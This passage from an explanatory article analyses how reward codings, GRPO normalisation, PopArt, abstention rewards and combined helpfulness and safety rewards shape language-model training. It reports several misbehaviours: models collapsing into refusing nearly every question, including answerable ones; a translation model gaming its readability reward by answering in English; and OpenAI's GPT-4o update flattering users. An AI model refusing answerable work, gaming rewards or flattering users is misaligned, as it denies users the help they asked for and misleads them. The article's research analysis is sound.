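| Coding (good, normal, bad) | Good | Normal | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, -1) | 1.22 | 0 | -1.22 |
| (10, 0, -10) | 1.22 | 0 | -1.22 |
| (1, 0, -3) | 0.98 | 0.39 | -1.37 |
| (3, 0, -1) | 1.37 | -0.39 | -0.98 |

Changing the reward for bad from -1 to -3 lowers the advantage of a bad reply only slightly, from -1.22 to -1.37. An engineer who makes this change probably wants fewer bad replies, but its larger effect is on normal replies, which training previously neither encouraged nor discouraged and now makes more likely. Training also reinforces good replies less strongly. With a KL penalty and no normalisation, the same change did not affect the odds between good and normal replies.

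Groups with all three labels may also become rare as the chatbot improves. With the shares of 20%, 60% and 20% used above, 68% of groups of eight contain all three. If training improves the shares to 50%, 48% and 2%, only 15% do, and 85% contain no bad reply. In a group of four good and four normal replies, each normal one gets -1, the same as a bad one would get in a group of four good and four bad. The number the engineer chose for normal therefore has less influence as the chatbot improves.

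A reward model's predictions seldom tie, so they avoid the two-value case, but normalisation can magnify the model's errors. After normalisation, scores of 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30 give the same advantages as 1, 0 and -1. If three replies are almost equally good, the differences between their scores may be mostly error, yet they produce advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

### Removing the division

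Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards because this gives extra weight to questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong, where the standard deviation is small. With rewards of 1 and 0, a question that one answer in eight gets right has a standard deviation of 0.33, and one that half get right has 0.5. Dividing by these values triples the advantages for the harder question and doubles them for the easier one.

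Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's division by reply length, which had penalized long wrong answers less per word than short ones.

Bay and Yearick measured how much extra weight dividing by the standard deviation gives to the easiest and hardest problems, using 215,608 mathematics problems for which they knew how often a model succeeded. The division raised those problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. With groups of eight answers, 44% of groups were all right or all wrong, and the model learns nothing from those groups with or without the division.

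It is still unclear whether dividing by the standard deviation does harm. Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO greatly shortened wrong answers while keeping performance about the same, but they also removed the division by length, and that change more likely explains the shorter answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested division by the standard deviation separately on an arithmetic puzzle and found that it generally lowered final performance. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence accurately and found that removing the division raised results by 0.06 on average.

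In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled. On an arithmetic puzzle, Heckel and colleagues found that GRPO and the leave-one-out method, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, both levelled off at around 74% correct. Methods that gave more weight to prompts with few right answers reached about 80%. One of these gives every wrong answer an advantage of -1, even when the whole group is wrong. On models that were already good at reasoning, none of these choices made a noticeable difference.

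Ordinal ratings give a separate reason to remove the division, which these two-label experiments could not test. Without the division, the distance between labels affects the advantages in every group. Under (1, 0, -3), four good and four bad replies get advantages of 2 and -2, while four good and four normal replies get 0.5 and -0.5. GRPO would give 1 and -1 in both cases. Even without the division, (1, 0, -3) still reinforces normal replies in the group of three, where the advantages are 1.67, 0.67 and -2.33, because subtracting the mean makes the normal reply's advantage positive.

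### Clipped scores in Atari games

Engineers were changing rewards to suit the training algorithm well before chatbots. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned seven video games from the screen image. Because the scale of scores varies greatly between games, the paper replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with -1, and left 0 unchanged. This *clipping* made it possible to use the same learning rate for all the games. The paper warned that it could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

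If good, normal and bad ratings are coded as (1, 0, -3) or (3, 0, -1), clipping to the range [-1, 1] turns both into (1, 0, -1). It turns (2, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 0), so a normal output gets the same reward as a good one. Unlike subtracting the mean, clipping gives a result that depends on where the engineer put zero.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, removed the clipping and used a method called PopArt to keep learning stable. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns the network is learning to predict, and trains the network on the normalised values. Whenever those statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in real points stay the same. The agent therefore still pursues the game's actual score.

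The PopArt agent behaved noticeably differently from the agent trained on clipped rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, van Hasselt and colleagues report, a pellet earns 25 points and a ghost at least 100. The clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent went straight for the valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to a discount factor that made both agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead.

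PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4%, but very large gains in a few games raised the mean to 34%. Training on unclipped rewards therefore changed the agents' behaviour much more consistently than it raised their scores.

The case for rescaling rewards is stronger when one network has to learn every game. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on all 57 games. Its median score was 59.7% of a human player's with clipping and 0.3% without, because games with large scores dominated the updates. PopArt with separate statistics for each game reached 107% on the unclipped rewards. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later agents mostly switched to learning a compressed version of each action's expected return.

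PopArt and GRPO both subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, but PopArt uses statistics for a whole game, while GRPO computes new ones for every prompt. In Pac-Man, a ghost is therefore always worth the same multiple of a pellet under PopArt. Under GRPO, the difference between a good and a normal reply can count for as much as the difference between a good and a bad one, depending on which other replies to the prompt are in the group.

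The table shows which features of a coding still have an effect under each procedure. The rows for language models apply when every reply gets a single reward.

| Procedure | Order | Spacing | Size | Zero point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Yes | No | No | No |
| KL penalty of strength b | Yes | Yes | Yes, relative to b | No |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | Yes | Yes | Only as a step size | In single updates, not on average |
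| Subtracting the group mean (Dr. GRPO) | Yes | Yes | Only as a step size | No |
| Group normalisation, three labels in the group | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Group normalisation, two labels in the group | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clipping to -1, 0 and 1 | Partly, since labels can merge | No | No | Yes |
| PopArt | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

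## Correct, "I don't know", wrong: a case where the effect has been measured

Most of the effects described so far follow from arithmetic, but chatbots that answer factual questions allow a more direct test. Their possible responses, from best to worst, are a correct answer, "I don't know" and a wrong answer. Software can usually label each response by comparing it with a reference answer, so the rewards don't depend on how strict each rater is or on a reward model that averages raters' opinions. An engineer can then train the same model several times on the same questions, changing only the *abstention reward* (the reward for "I don't know"), and count how often each version abstains.

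### The confidence below which abstaining pays

Abstaining is a sure middle outcome, and answering is a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when the chatbot's chance of being right is above m. If each word stands for the reward for that outcome,

m = (abstain - wrong) / (correct - wrong)

When a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores -1, the *abstention threshold* m is 0.5 plus half the abstention reward. Abstention rewards of -0.5, -0.25, 0 and 0.3 give thresholds of 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.65.

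Many papers instead fix the rewards for correct answers and abstentions at 1 and 0, and vary the penalty λ for a wrong answer. The threshold is then λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.82 for a penalty of 4.5. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input rather than classify it.

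Many tests of language models give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so m is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. A guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it scores 0.003 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. They propose penalising errors, giving abstention zero or partial credit, and telling the model the penalties. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the birthday guess scores -0.99 on average.

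The threshold describes what a model should do if it accurately estimates its chance of being right and maximises expected reward, but training may not produce such a model.

### Four abstention rewards, two small models

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two models, with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams (the MedMCQA dataset). They added "I don't know" to the four options and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of test questions with each outcome.

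| Abstention reward | m | 2B correct | 2B wrong | 2B "I don't know" | 4B correct | 4B wrong | 4B "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| -0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41 |

Both models abstain more as m rises, as the theory predicts. The first row also fits the theory exactly. The most likely of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so with a threshold of 0.25 abstaining never increases the expected reward, and neither model abstained.

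The difference between the models probably comes from their accuracy before training. Without the option to abstain, the 2B model initially got 46.8% of the questions right. Answering everything therefore scores higher than abstaining on everything at a threshold of 0.375 but not at 0.5, where its abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78%. The 4B model initially got 67.5% right, above all four thresholds, and its abstention rate rises without a jump.

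The test set had only about 100 questions, so a measured rate near 50% could be off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The 4B model's rise from 6.5% to 16% could partly be chance, but the 2B model's jump could not.

The experiment shows that the coding controls how often a model abstains. It gives less support to the claim that training on a coding produces the best behaviour under that coding. With the option to abstain, the untrained 4B model got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong, a net score of 38.1 under (1, 0, -1). Training with those rewards lowered the score to 28.7, while training with an abstention reward of 0.3 gave 37.7 under the same scoring. These gaps are not much larger than the noise, but they give no sign that the 4B model learned to abstain according to the confidence threshold set by its rewards.

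Jha and colleagues also tried teaching the 2B model to abstain before reinforcement learning. In one version, they had it imitate "I don't know" on the questions it had originally got wrong. On MedMCQA this model hardly responded to the coding afterwards, abstaining on 4%, 8%, 7% and 5% of questions at rewards of -0.5, -0.25, 0 and 0.1. On the mathematics problems of the MATH dataset, the same procedure produced a model that responded strongly:

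| Abstention reward | m | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.95 | 0.025 | 25.2 | 69.4 | 5.4 |
| -0.5 | 0.25 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 44.4 |
| -0.25 | 0.375 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 81.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 96.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 98.2 |

Jha and colleagues say that "I don't know" made up about 60% of answers after the imitation stage and that the model could not recover from this. That may explain the results on MATH, but not why abstention was so rare on MedMCQA.

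Without the imitation stage, the 2B model never learned to abstain on MATH. Before training, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of attempts. With eight attempts per problem, about one problem in 400 would produce an abstention, so the algorithm almost never had one to reward.

### Two labels against three

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared rewards that score "I don't know" as a wrong answer with rewards that score it halfway between right and wrong. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. They also varied the abstention reward for Llama. The results below are for Llama on CRAG when it was given retrieved documents.

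| Rewards (correct, "I don't know", wrong) | m | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| (1, -1, -1) | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| (1, -0.5, -1) | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| (1, 0, -1) | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| (1, 0.5, -1) | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

When correct answers earned 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earned -1, the model answered the most questions correctly but almost stopped abstaining. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every output earns the same reward, so training does not favour abstaining. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0 halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by less than 4 percentage points. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained on (1, 0, -1) abstained 84.5% of the time, so it was not refusing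 at random.

Wei and colleagues call 0 the best abstention reward because it gives the highest "truthfulness", which they define as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. But that score uses the coding (1, 0, -1), so it should favour a model trained on the same coding. It is fairer to compare the models across different values of m. From the figures in the table, the model that never abstains is better only if "I don't know" is worth less than about -0.69, or m is below 0.16. Anyone who wants a chatbot to say "I don't know" whenever it has less than a 16% chance of being right should prefer the model trained with three rewards.

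Llama also responded much more gradually than the 2B model in Jha and colleagues' experiment. Its abstention rate rose by only 18 points as m went from 0.25 to 0.75.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward at the other end of the scale. A reply earns 1 if retrieved documents don't contradict anything in it, and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns as much as a correct answer (m = 1). A model that maximises this reward should abstain unless it is certain. Yet the paper's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on 55.2% of questions in the PopQA test and 27.5% in the GPQA test. On the PopQA questions it did answer, its accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

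The KL penalty explains why the model kept answering. It preserves the relative odds of replies that earn equal rewards. Correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so their ratio stays as it was in the original model while wrong answers become rarer. If the original model gives 90% correct answers, 8% wrong ones and 2% abstentions to a question, removing the wrong answers leaves it answering 98% of the time. If it starts with 1% correct, 89% wrong and 10% abstentions, it ends up abstaining 91% of the time.

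### Drifting into silence

A KL penalty can also fail to keep a model answering. Che and colleagues show how rewards of (1, 0, -λ) can teach a model to refuse every question, including ones it would almost certainly get right.

In their analysis, a chatbot first decides whether to answer. It answers with probability a, which depends on a score v that training can raise or lower. A very low v means that a is close to 0. If an answer has a chance q of being right, answering gains q - λ(1 - q) on average compared with abstaining. With a KL penalty of strength b, training pushes v up or down by an amount proportional to

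a(1 - a) × [q - λ(1 - q) - b(v - v₀)]

where v₀ is the score in the reference model. The last term in the brackets is the KL penalty, which pulls v back towards v₀.

The factor a(1 - a) is 0.25 when the chatbot answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. It multiplies everything in the brackets, so the reward signal and the pull back towards the reference model both shrink as the chatbot stops answering.

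This does harm mainly because a real network uses the same weights for all questions. If each question had its own v, the score would rise on questions worth answering and fall on the others. One simulation by Che and colleagues has a penalty of 4.5 and equal numbers of easy and hard questions, with a 90% chance of a correct answer on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones. On average, answering an easy question gains 0.9 - 0.45 = 0.45, and answering a hard one loses 3.6 - 0.2 = 3.4. The hard questions therefore lower the chatbot's general tendency to answer more than seven times as strongly as the easy ones raise it. The network nearly stops answering before it has learned to tell the two kinds apart, and it then gets very little signal to learn from.

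Mean reward rises throughout the collapse, so the reward curve doesn't reveal the problem. It rises because, in this example, answering every question earns an average of -1.475 per question, while answering none earns 0.

According to the analysis, the collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses reward on average, because the average chance of being right is below the abstention threshold.
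- All questions share a decision mechanism that relies on a confidence signal with a limited range, so it separates easy questions from hard ones only slowly.
- Abstaining is an action the model can choose during training.

Che and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on short factual questions, using an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else, including the KL penalty. The median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that errors on the hard questions made the model stop answering the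 easy ones.

The collapse is not always permanent. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as quickly and almost never answered for about 6,000 steps, but by step 7,900 its median probability of answering had returned to 1.0. This was a single run, and few engineers would keep training for thousands of steps after a model had stopped answering.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse in *KARL* with rewards of (1, 0, -1). Their Llama model began with 38.7% correct answers and 55.3% wrong ones on the Natural Questions dataset, so answering every question would have earned a negative reward on average. When they trained it on batches of 64, it soon abstained on every question. They attribute this to the many groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, in which "I don't know" always has a positive advantage. Jha and colleagues' 2B model also stopped answering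 only when the threshold was above its original accuracy.

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Llama with retrieved documents started with more right answers than wrong ones, so answering every question gained reward. That is probably one reason their model did not collapse.

### A penalty of 4.5 that acts like a penalty of 1

GRPO adds another problem once answers become rare. A group of eight outputs will then usually contain either eight abstentions, which teach the model nothing, or seven abstentions and one answer. In the second case the group has only two distinct rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels their size. The answer's advantage is √7 = 2.65 if it is right and -2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. On average, the push towards answering is

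q × 2.65 - (1 - q) × 2.65 = (2q - 1) × 2.65

which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. An engineer who set the penalty to 4.5 wanted the model to answer only above 0.82. Instead, training encourages it to answer questions on which it has a 60% or 70% chance of being right.

When answers are common, the penalty still pushes the model away from answering those same questions. Che and colleagues find that the two pressures balance when the model answers with a probability on the order of one divided by the number of outputs per group. On questions between the two thresholds, that number therefore determines how often the model answers, although engineers usually choose it based on cost and stability.

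They confirmed the effect by training a small decision layer on signals from a real model. Once answers were rare, the average push was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Replacing groups in which every output abstains with newly sampled ones doesn't help either, because the average push per sampled output stays the same. With a penalty of 1, as in Wei and colleagues' main experiment, normalisation changes nothing because the intended threshold is already 0.5.

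### Deciding at deployment

Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × Y + 1 - (Y - c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a weight above 1. When people use the chatbot, software shows the answer only if c is above λ / (1 + λ), and otherwise shows "I don't know".

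The squared term rewards the model for reporting its confidence honestly. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(q - c), so the best report is c = q. This slope has no factor that vanishes when the model becomes cautious, so training pushes a report that has fallen too low back up.

The first term stops the model from giving wrong answers on purpose. Without it, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 1 - 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 on average by reporting its confidence honestly, but it could earn 1 by giving an answer it knows to be false and reporting 0. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 0.6 + 0.79 = 1.39 on average, and the deliberate error still earns 1.

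In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. In the single run with 7 billion parameters, the share answered ended at 98% and accuracy at 94%. An engineer can change the penalty later without retraining, because λ appears only in the rule for showing answers.

The evidence for the repair is still narrow. Che and colleagues used one family of models, short factual questions, and training sets designed to make answering everything a losing strategy. They used a small added component to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so they did not test whether a model can reliably report its confidence in words. In the collapse experiments, the model also had to choose between answering and refusing at its first token, while an ordinary chatbot can refuse in many ways and at any point in its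 reply.

An independent experiment gives the idea partial support. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared reinforcement learning with a separate selector, a network that estimates whether an answer is right and withholds doubtful ones. They scored answers with 1 - τ for correct, 0 for an abstention and -τ for wrong, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at τ. Their changes to reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains. On the TriviaQA dataset, the selector let through answers to 30.9% of questions, with an error rate of 14.5%. A filter based on the original model's confidence let through answers to 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%.

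However, when Terven and colleagues applied the same selector to a different dataset, it scored worse than never answering would have. A confidence estimate that works on one kind of question can be too high on another, and a threshold at deployment can't correct that.

Training for a particular penalty may also have advantages. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which models each trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high.

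### Rewards that vary by question

Several groups have kept abstention in training but made its reward depend on the question. *KARL* gives "I don't know" a reward of 1 if none of the sampled answers to the question is right, and -1 if at least one is. To avoid an early collapse, Gao and colleagues start by rewarding only correct answers on half the training questions.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive an abstention reward of 1 - 2p, where p is the share of right answers among the attempts in the group. Using this reward directly in GRPO would change the group's mean and standard deviation, and so the advantages of the answers too. They therefore keep the abstention reward at 0 and add 1 - 2p to each abstention's advantage after normalisation.

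In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) train agents that search Wikipedia before answering. Their method, AWA-RL, measures the success rate p on each question beforehand and sets the abstention reward to 1 - p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the reward if the agent abstains more or less often than expected.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the model's accuracy on a question is below a chosen level τ. The reward for abstaining rises from -0.5 to 0.5 as that probability rises from 0 to 1. With τ = 0.5, one right answer and three wrong ones give a probability of 0.81 and a reward of 0.31.

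A fixed abstention reward doesn't treat all questions as equally difficult, because difficulty already affects the expected reward for answering. Under (1, 0, -1), an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.8 on average and one with a 10% chance earns -0.8, so the model earns more by answering the first question and declining the second. This contradicts Pan and colleagues' justification for this kind of adjustment, which is that a fixed abstention reward ignores differences in difficulty.

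Their formula doesn't move the threshold either. Answering earns 2p - 1 and abstaining would earn 1 - 2p, so answering is still better when p is above 0.5. In GRPO with rewards of (1, 0, -1), an abstention already has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones in its group, and a negative one in the reverse case. Adding 1 - 2p increases the magnitude of that advantage but never changes its sign.

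The other methods also have thresholds. The table shows the point at which answering and abstaining earn the same average reward, ignoring AWA-RL's later adjustment and a small penalty in *CalibraRL* for misplaced confidence.

| Method | Correct, wrong | Abstention reward | Abstention threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARL | 1, -1 | 1 if no sampled answer is right, otherwise -1 | About 0.2 if the group has seven other attempts, lower with more |
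| TIAR | 1, -1 | 1 - 2p | 0.5 |
| AWA-RL | 1, 0 | 1 - p^γ | 0.5 for γ = 1, 0.25 for γ = 0.2 |
| CalibraRL | 1, -1 | -0.5 to 0.5, depending on τ | 0.5 for τ = 0.5 |

KARL's threshold depends on the number of attempts because a larger group is more likely to contain a lucky right answer, which makes abstaining less worthwhile. AWA-RL's courage setting also effectively sets a threshold, since lowering γ makes answering worthwhile at a lower chance of success.

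A fixed abstention reward does treat all errors as equally serious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives confidence thresholds for answering of 0.5 and 0.99. An easy question about a drug dose should have a higher threshold than a hard one about an old film, because a mistake about the dose can injure someone. The threshold doesn't need to account for how likely the model is to make a mistake, because the expected reward already does.

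Which of these methods looks better also depends on how heavily errors are penalised. On Natural Questions, KARL's Llama model gave 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong answers, against 34.9% and 11.5% for the model trained on fixed rewards of (1, 0, -1). KARL therefore adds 7.8 percentage points of correct answers and 5.2 points of wrong ones, so it does better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a correct one. For Qwen, it adds 14.4 points of correct answers and 19.1 points of wrong ones, which lowers the limit to 0.75, so the fixed rewards do better even when the penalty only equals the reward. Gao and colleagues report higher reliability for KARL with both models, but their reliability score uses its own weighting of errors against abstentions.

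Varying the reward by question may still help in training, even if it poorly reflects what an abstention is worth. AWA-RL provides the best evidence. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained a search agent from scratch, a fixed abstention reward of 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of questions, although the threshold for abstaining was also 0.05. With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, the agent refused 24.6%.

AWA-RL's advantage was smaller for agents that had first imitated a stronger model. With a fixed reward of 0.2, such an agent got 48.8% right and refused 23.9%. With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, it got 52.9% right and refused 19.2%, with almost the same proportion of wrong answers. At a threshold of 0.8, though, a fixed reward of 0.8 did slightly better than any AWA-RL setting.

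The gains from TIAR and *CalibraRL* are harder to distinguish from chance. TIAR beat fixed rewards of (1, 0, -1) on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run, and chance alone would produce at least 17 wins about a third of the time. *CalibraRL* gave more accurate answers than fixed rewards overall, but replacing its variable abstention reward with 0 lowered its score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) by only 0.2 points for one model and 0.6 for the other. Changing τ from 0.25 to 0.75 also had little effect on that score.

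Letting the user state the threshold is a more direct way to vary it. In Pan and colleagues' scheme, the user chooses a risk level t between 0 and 1, and the abstention reward is 2t - 1. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn -1, the threshold is t. Getting one model to follow many thresholds is difficult. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a model trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold in its prompt made decisions that were insensitive to it, and in another experiment a single model given different penalties responded only weakly to them.

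## Adding a coded rating to other rewards

Developers want a chatbot's replies to be helpful, safe and accurate, so they often score these qualities separately and add the scores. The scale of each coding then matters, because a rating coded (5, 0, -5) counts five times as much in the total as one coded (1, 0, -1).

### Rates of exchange

Suppose raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, and a user asks how to unblock a drain. Reply A recommends a mixture of cleaners that clears the drain but gives off toxic gas, so it is good on helpfulness and bad on safety. Reply B only tells the user to call a plumber and doesn't warn against mixing cleaners, so it is bad on helpfulness and normal on safety. With helpfulness coded (1, 0, -1), the totals are:

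| Coding of safety | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, -1) | 1 - 1 = 0 | -1 + 0 = -1 | A |
| (1, 0, -5) | 1 - 5 = -4 | -1 + 0 = -1 | B |

The helpfulness and safety codings together determine how much extra helpfulness makes up for a drop in safety. Going from bad to good on helpfulness adds 2 points. Going from normal to bad on safety subtracts 1 point under the first safety coding and 5 under the second, which is more than any gain in helpfulness can offset. Going from good to normal on safety subtracts only 1 point under both safety codings, so a chatbot can still offset that drop by being a little more helpful.

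Any penalty above 2 makes reply B score higher. Penalties of -3 and -5 rank every combination of labels in the same order, so they lead to different choices only when a reply's labels are uncertain. Suppose a reply is sure to be good on helpfulness but has a chance p of being bad on safety, and is otherwise normal. With a penalty of x, its average reward is 1 - xp, which is higher than reply B's -1 whenever p is below 2/x. This limit is 67% for a penalty of 3, 40% for 5 and 2% for 100. An engineer who picks -5 because it ranks some sample replies sensibly is therefore also training the chatbot to prefer a risk of toxic gas of up to 40% over an unhelpful answer.

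Separate ratings of helpfulness and safety don't show how much of one a rater would give up for the other. An engineer would have to ask people directly, for example by having them choose between a more helpful reply and a safer one.

Training one reward model on both kinds of judgement avoids having to add two rewards, but it seems to lose information. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. When at least one of the two specialised models got a test item right, the mixed model also got it right 57% of the time on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. This comparison favours the specialised models, which have two chances at each item, but the mixed models also often did worse than the single model specialised for the task.

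### Rates set by the data

A rating influences training only to the extent that it differs between replies. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when GRPO adds up uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between each reward and the final advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 1, the total has a standard deviation of √26 ≈ 5.1, and the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20. The policy will learn mostly from the first reward, even if the engineer considered the two equally important.

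They saw this when they trained a Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in simple English instead of Japanese and received a readability score of 0.99.

Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them up. Trained this way, the same model scored 0.69 on readability and 0.66 on accuracy. A language model judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the model trained with GRPO.

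This remedy also removes differences in reward size that an engineer chose on purpose. Suppose four of the eight replies in a group are good on helpfulness and four are bad. After normalisation, the good ones are 2 points ahead. If one of the eight is bad on safety and the rest are normal, it falls 3.02 points behind, whether the code for bad is -1 or -5. If four are bad on safety, each falls only 2 points behind. A helpful but unsafe reply like A therefore loses to an unhelpful but safe one like B in the first case and ties with it in the second. The penalty for each unsafe reply shrinks as the chatbot produces more of them, up to half the group.

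Engineers can regain some control by multiplying the normalised rewards by weights, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) do with a similar method in *GDPO*, but changing a weight may have little effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers to AIME competition problems exceeded the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 clearly did.

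Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model preferring whichever reward is easier to obtain. The relative size of the two rewards suggests a more specific reason. If we ignore normalisation, a short answer's expected reward is its probability of being right plus the weight w, while a long answer's is only its probability of being right. Suppose a long answer is right 70% of the time and a short one 30%. The short answer then has the higher expected reward for any w above 0.4, so weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 favour it and 0.25 does not.

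They got better results by giving the length reward only to correct answers. In the example, a short answer then gets 0.3 × (1 + w), which is at most 0.6, so the long answer gets a higher reward at every weight they tried. On AIME, this change raised their method's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

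On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI stated on 2 May that ChatGPT's training combines reward signals from several sources, and that their relative weighting shapes the resulting behaviour. It said the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, offline tests generally looked good and a small trial with users seemed to go well, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No test before release specifically tracked sycophancy.

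OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have combined to contribute to sycophancy. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so OpenAI thought it had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI gives no weights and describes no training run without the thumbs signal, so its account doesn't establish how much that signal contributed. In a shorter, earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

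The arithmetic makes the suspected mechanism at least plausible. When the primary reward is the only signal, its correlation with the total is 1. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, adding an uncorrelated signal with the same standard deviation lowers this to 0.71, even though the primary reward is unchanged. If the new signal partly conflicts with the primary one, with a correlation of -0.5 between them, the primary reward's correlation with the total falls to 0.5.

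### Fitting the numbers to the other reward

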